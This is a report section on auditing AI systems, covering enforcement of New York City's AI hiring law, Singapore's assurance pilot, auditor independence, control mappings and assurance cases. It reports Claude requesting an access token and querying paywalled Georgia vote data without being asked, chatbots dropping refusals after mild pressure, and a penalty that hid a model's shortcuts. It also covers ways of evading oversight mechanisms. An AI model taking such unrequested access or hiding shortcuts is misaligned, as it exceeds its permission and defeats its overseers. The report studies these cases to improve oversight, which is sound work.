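Missing data was a serious problem in the audits they did find. Most audits reported ratios that met the 0.8 rule, but the researchers found that many of the tools could have failed it once applicants of unknown sex or race were counted. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

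The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The gap suggests that the two offices applied different standards, which agreeing on a decision rule beforehand would have helped to prevent.

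The department relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that offers such audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

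Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, but with priorities that extend well beyond hiring software.

### Singapore's test of live systems

Singapore tried a more technical approach in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be live or on its way to release. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it, using technical tests rather than checks on procedures.

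For the lender, a test like this would cover the payslip reader, the instruction template and the connected tools as well as the language model. The error with gross and net income arose in the components around the model, so a benchmark of the model alone would probably have missed it.

The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). This makes such testing expensive to repeat after every update. The organisers also drew on the pilot for a voluntary starter kit, which initially covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*).

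The pilot shows that outside firms can test working products, which is useful in a field with few established methods. It is weak evidence about the quality of AI products in general, because the 17 organisations that agreed to outside testing are unlikely to be typical.

### Who pays the auditor, and what follows a bad result

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but still has an interest in being hired again next year.

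The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants also polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much was due to the payment alone. But most of these changes would be easy to copy. A financial regulator could collect a fee from every lender, assign the auditors itself and recheck a few of their cases.

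An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI models to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work.

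Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes independence rules under which neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor. The auditor must get all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. These limits protect trade secrets and model weights, but make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence for a finding that the developer later disputes.

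The audit report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more.

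The vendor of the language model in the lender's agent might be a frontier developer, though the lender is not. The vendor's report would help the lender judge how the vendor manages catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone build weapons, but it would not cover payslips.

A bad finding has more force if the consequences are fixed in advance. The lender could agree with its auditor that a single refund over €50 without a grant will suspend the agent's authority to pay such refunds. Officers would then pay them by hand until the lender had found the cause and the auditor had checked a further month of payments. An undecidable verdict should also have consequences, because otherwise the lender would benefit from losing an incriminating log. For example, the same suspension could apply if the lender did not start keeping the missing record within 30 days.

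## What a table of controls proves and does not prove

Auditing even one narrow claim takes a lot of work. A customer who asks the lender how it meets its AI principles will probably get a mapping, which is easier to produce. This table matches principles to controls, or one framework's controls to another's. Even if every cell is accurate, readers may infer far more from the table than it establishes.

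### Two published mappings

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches the checks in Singapore's AI Verify to the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. One row pairs AI Verify's transparency checks 1.1 to 1.5 with the standard's control group A.8, on information for interested parties. A.8 covers user documentation, external reporting, communication of incidents and information for other interested parties.

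This row is useful if the lender already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the documents it wrote for A.8 are a sensible place to look for evidence of transparency. But the lender can't tell from the row which of the four controls corresponds to which check, or whether any applicant ever received a notice.

The row that includes event logs is much vaguer. It groups seven controls, from system requirements to logging, and matches the group to 31 numbered entries under nine headings, including reproducibility, security and human oversight. That allows 217 pairings, and a reader can't tell which are intended.

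The other mapping comes from Stanford and belongs to a framework with 37 principles, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes its table of 48 controls, each classified by domain, by function (such as preventive or corrective) and by the principles it serves. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* uses the framework to place common proposals for overseeing agents. Three of its rows concern mechanisms that the lender uses:

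| Mechanism | Named controls | Primary principles |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Real-time monitoring, monitoring and performance indicators, context-to-output lineage | Accountability, safety, security |
| Stop switches | Agent kill switch | Human-centred, safety |
| Human in the loop | Approval gate for sensitive actions, enforced human review, dual control for high-risk categories | Fundamental rights, human-centred, safety |

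These assignments are judgements. For example, AI Verify accepts logs as evidence of reproducibility, but Stanford's logging row doesn't include that principle. Stanford Law School describes the result as "auditable, defensible, and actionable". "Auditable" is fair in a limited sense, because a named control gives an auditor something to ask for, but the evidence has to come from the company's own system.

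### Six claims behind one cell

If the lender copies the approval gate into its own table and writes "yes" beside it, readers could take that "yes" to mean any of six things.

| Claim | What it means at the lender | Evidence | How it can be false when the claim above it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control is named | A policy requires approval of refunds over €50 | The policy | (first claim) |
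| It exists | Engineers have built and installed the gate | Code and release record | The policy came first and the software is late |
| It runs | The gate is deciding on requests now | Recent entries in its log | Somebody left it in observing mode |
| It covers every route | No refund over €50 can avoid it | The processor's payments matched to grants | The agent has a second password |
| It works | Officers reject refunds that the lender doesn't owe | Planted errors | Officers approve everything |
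| It achieves the aim | Applicants' rights are safer | Complaints, outcomes and reviewed cases | The lender still refuses loans because of wrong incomes |

A filled cell establishes only the first claim. Suppose an auditor thinks each of the other five claims has a 90% chance of being true if the one above it is true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The auditor also can't safely infer a claim from the ones below it. For example, the lender might pay no wrong refunds in March because the agent happened to request none, even if the gate was off all month.

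A control can have a name before it is running, as happened with an election safeguard for Claude. In early 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude would soon direct people with voting questions to TurboVote, a site with vetted information. Journalists put six such questions to Claude for Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, and it never suggested the site. A spokesperson said bugs had delayed the feature.

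In a later failure, a control existed and ran but gave way under very mild pressure. The broadcaster NPR tested five chatbots as part of its reporting on the 2026 US midterms (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). All five at first refused to recommend candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). After two or three prompts, some with a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates to consider. NPR used fictional voters and only a few prompts, so the test doesn't show how often real voters get such lists.

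### In production, but adequate against whom?

Whether a control works also depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, of which six monitor, seven verify and seven enforce. They came from 27 candidates, and each had to have academic support, relevant vendor evidence and a distinct function. The vendor evidence was documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, captured in May 2026.

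Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating for readiness. This means that a major vendor already has the commercial foundation in production, so it supports the claim "it exists" for that vendor's product. Ansari then rated every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. The results for users and deployers differ sharply:

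| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of these mechanisms depend on a platform's meters, filters and access controls, which a highly capable deployer, such as a state, can avoid by running a model on its own machines. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a deployer and three partly effective: hardware attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits.

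A lender that worries about dishonest applicants can look at the row for users. Its regulator also has to look at the row for deployers, because the lender itself might switch off a filter or misreport what it runs. The same control can therefore get a "yes" in the lender's risk assessment and a "no" in the regulator's.

Ansari checked the readiness ratings with a second rater, who independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Given how often each rater used each rating, they would have agreed on 19/49 of the mechanisms by chance, so

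κ = (5/7 − 19/49) / (1 − 19/49) ≈ 0.53

A weighted version, which treats one-step differences as minor, gives 0.74. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move that figure by about 0.13. More importantly, only one person rated the mechanisms against the adversaries, so the finding that none is adequate against a state-level deployer rests on that person's judgement. The finding is still persuasive, because a government with its own hardware has little need of a vendor's platform.

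### Accurate entries that mislead

What a company measures can be a poor substitute for the principle. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that collects compliance evidence automatically. The software assessed compliance with Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data governance, by checking where data was stored. But Article 10 is largely about whether the data used to build a system is suitable, representative and examined for bias. A supplier could store all its data in Frankfurt and still have trained its scoring model only on salaried employees.

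Anthropic used a more relevant measure before the midterms. It tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the elections, using more than 200 prompts with three variations each. AI Productivity reports that Claude did so 92% to 95% of the time. That is good evidence that the control runs, but a model can search and still repeat an outdated deadline, so somebody also has to check the answers.

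A measure can also get worse once people have a reason to aim at it (Goodhart's law). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari explains that a developer can stay below this line by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computing power when the model answers. For example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model gets one attempt at each question might need only 10²⁴ if it gets many. This doesn't prove that any developer has used these methods to escape regulation. But the effect did occur when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, because the penalty hid shortcuts instead of stopping them.

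Controls often cover some routes to a model better than others. McQue also covered a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were inaccurate or outdated, as were a third of Claude's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used its developer interface, through which other companies' software calls the model. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

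If Anthropic's explanation is right, the safeguards were missing on one route. If the nonprofit is right, they were present on the website but made little difference. The table entry "Election safeguards: yes" would be accurate in either case. Proof News found the same problem in 2024. When asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, GPT-4 answered yes through the developer interface, while the consumer chatbots correctly warned that the law restricts such clothing near polling places. The lender's agent also calls a vendor's model through a developer interface, so a safeguard that the vendor describes for its public chatbot may not protect the lender's applicants.

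Systems also change after they are assessed. States United's *AI and Elections* began with 497 responses from Google AI and ChatGPT, collected in September and October 2025. Around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, especially for election questions. After that, even accurate ratings of the summaries might not describe what voters saw. Ansari's own table has started to go out of date in the same way, because part of the evidence for one of the fifteen mechanisms was an OpenAI evaluation platform that was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. Every row of a mapping therefore needs a date and a system version, and the rows affected by a new release should be reassessed.

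Two entries in a table can both be true even if the controls they describe conflict. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and offers customers a zero-retention option. OpenAI could truthfully list the logs under accountability and the option under privacy, but no customer can have both the full log and zero retention. The lender should therefore record the settings it chose rather than the features the vendor offers.

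Finally, parts that each pass their own test can fail in combination. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports a possible case. Anthropic was using Claude internally to collect public data for a statistics project. An old version of a Georgia state website issued access tokens to visitors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). Without being asked to, Claude requested a token and used it to query vote counts that the state normally charges for. Anthropic said Claude accessed no individual voter records, and the company has since added measures to block such actions.

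The task was approved, the website issued a token as programmed, and the dashboard accepted it. But the old website and the model's unprompted actions could each count as a fault, so this isn't a pure example of a system failing while every component works as intended. The lender could have a purer one if its payslip reader correctly returned net income and its scoring model correctly scored gross income. Each would pass its own test, but together they would wrongly refuse some applicants because the model would treat net income as gross. A table with one row per component would not cover the connection between them.

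### What mappings are good for

These problems are reasons to read a mapping carefully, but the lender is still better off with one. An empty cell can be more informative than a full one. If the lender lists its controls and finds none for repeatability, it has probably found a gap before an auditor or applicant does.

*AspisAI* (2026) tests whether software can find such gaps. The researchers invented an electricity company, created evidence on four subjects such as access control and incident response, and deliberately left some of that evidence out. Knowing the correct answers let them score the software, although a real company's gaps are likely to be messier. A language model can also propose matches between standards. The software accepts a match only if both requirements exist, the type of relationship is permitted, and the match is consistent with references published by NIST, the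 American standards agency. These checks should stop the model from inventing a clause, but an accepted match doesn't show whether a control works.

A mapping also lets a company collect evidence once and use it several times. In *AI Trust OS*, a single run gathered evidence for five frameworks, covering security, health data and AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly proposes that one assessment of an agent should be able to meet evidence requirements under several regimes. The lender could give its match of payments to grants to its financial regulator, its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor and its customers. This saves work, but one faulty check would mislead all three.

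Mappings also help assign responsibility. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) applies a shared set of controls to transport systems that no single organisation fully controls. The lender is in a similar position. It could add a column assigning responsibility for the scoring model's version to the supplier, payment records to the processor and the instruction template to its own head of engineering. The lender would then know who has to explain a control's failure.

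Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, supports a single set of controls and evidence but warns that tables matching one framework's controls to another's are incomplete and sometimes misleading. Dhiman compares the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. They differ in three ways that matching the vocabulary can't remove:

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
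|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it governs | The AI system and the parties' roles | Risk management over the system's life | The organisation's management system |
| How the lender's scoring model gets its level of risk | Credit scoring is on a list | The lender measures risk in context | The lender assesses risk within its own procedures |

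If the lender measured very little harm from its scoring model, it might reasonably give the model a low priority under the NIST framework, but the model would still be high-risk under the AI Act. These distinctions hold even though Dhiman's scheme is conceptual and has had no long-term field test.

A good mapping therefore specifies what kind of match it makes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) limits its table to "alignment at the level of control purpose rather than article-by-article compliance". Readers can then see that matched controls have similar aims, but that compliance with each article still has to be assessed.

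### Agreement on a principle does not justify the control

The older criticism concerns the principles themselves, which fill the first column of these tables. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles or similar statements. Many had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

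Doctors broadly share the aim of helping the patient and have legal duties to put the patient's interests first, while AI developers answer mainly to their employers and shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history with detailed norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish misconduct. Without these, a word such as "fairness" can hide deep disagreement among the people who endorse it.

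Mittelstadt holds that each step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification, and this applies directly to mappings. Near-universal support for transparency doesn't settle whether the lender should explain only refusals or also tell people why they got a loan on worse terms. *From What to How* (2019) takes a similar view of the gap between principles and practice, which it attributes partly to subjectivity and a lack of standardisation. The lender should record why it chose each requirement, but a two-column table usually has no room for the reasons.

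*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits while there are no formal, universal standards. Auditors can then look for ways a system might fail its owner's stated aims before it is released. This is a modest defence of the principles, and it works only if the auditors can delay the release.

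Since 2019, the AI Act has also given providers and deployers duties that authorities can enforce, which weakens Mittelstadt's point about accountability. But it does not require the lender to put the applicant first, as a doctor must do for a patient. The delay in the technical standards suggests that methods for turning principles into practice are still immature.

### Assurance cases

Another reply is to make principles part of an argument. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of safety cases in Britain's offshore industry to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion.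 Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare also often rely on such cases before approving a system.

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes at the top, a strategy explains how smaller claims support it, and each smaller claim leads down to evidence. The writer also states the context and the assumptions. For the lender's refunds, a short case might look like this:

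| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Fewer than 1% of the refunds over €50 that the agent pays are wrong |
| Context | Refund rule version 6, all payments through one processor |
| Strategy | Show that officers see every request, that few requests are wrong, and that officers catch most of those |
| Claim 1 and evidence | Every payment had an officer's approval: payments matched to grants |
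| Claim 2 and evidence | At most 2% of requests are wrong: a checked random sample |
| Claim 3 and evidence | Officers catch at least 71% of wrong requests: planted errors |
| Assumption | Planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones |

The figure of 71% is the cautious end of the range for officers who caught 80 of 100 planted errors. If 2% of requests are wrong and officers miss 29% of those, 0.58% of all requests become wrong payments. Officers approve the other 98%, so the share of wrong payments is

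0.0058 / (0.98 + 0.0058) ≈ 0.59%

which supports the main claim. But if real errors are subtler and officers catch only 40% of them, the share rises to about 1.2% and the claim fails. The auditor now knows which assumption to attack. In a table of controls, "approval gate: yes" would look the same in both situations.

Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. Their template has claims about justice, benefit, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency supporting them. They consider a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use in the intended setting, and they want those people to help build and check the case. This approach shows trade-offs that separate rows would hide, such as a benefit to one group that harms another. The worked example is a hypothetical robotaxi service, so it doesn't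 show that the method improves decisions about real systems. The lender can estimate a rate of wrong refunds, but it would struggle to find comparable evidence that no refused applicant could reasonably object.

Critics of safety cases worry most about bias in the people who write them. A company usually commissions the case to get approval, so its staff look for evidence that the system is safe. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warned that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports an existing conclusion. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined an example of this, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for its safety case had assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service must be safe, and the case missed the key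 dangers.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) responded to such criticism by asking writers to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the refund case, the list would include a second password for the payment system, officers who recognise the planted errors, and a sample drawn before the latest template. The lender's own team may overlook the most damaging defeaters, so it should pay somebody outside the team to write the case against the system.
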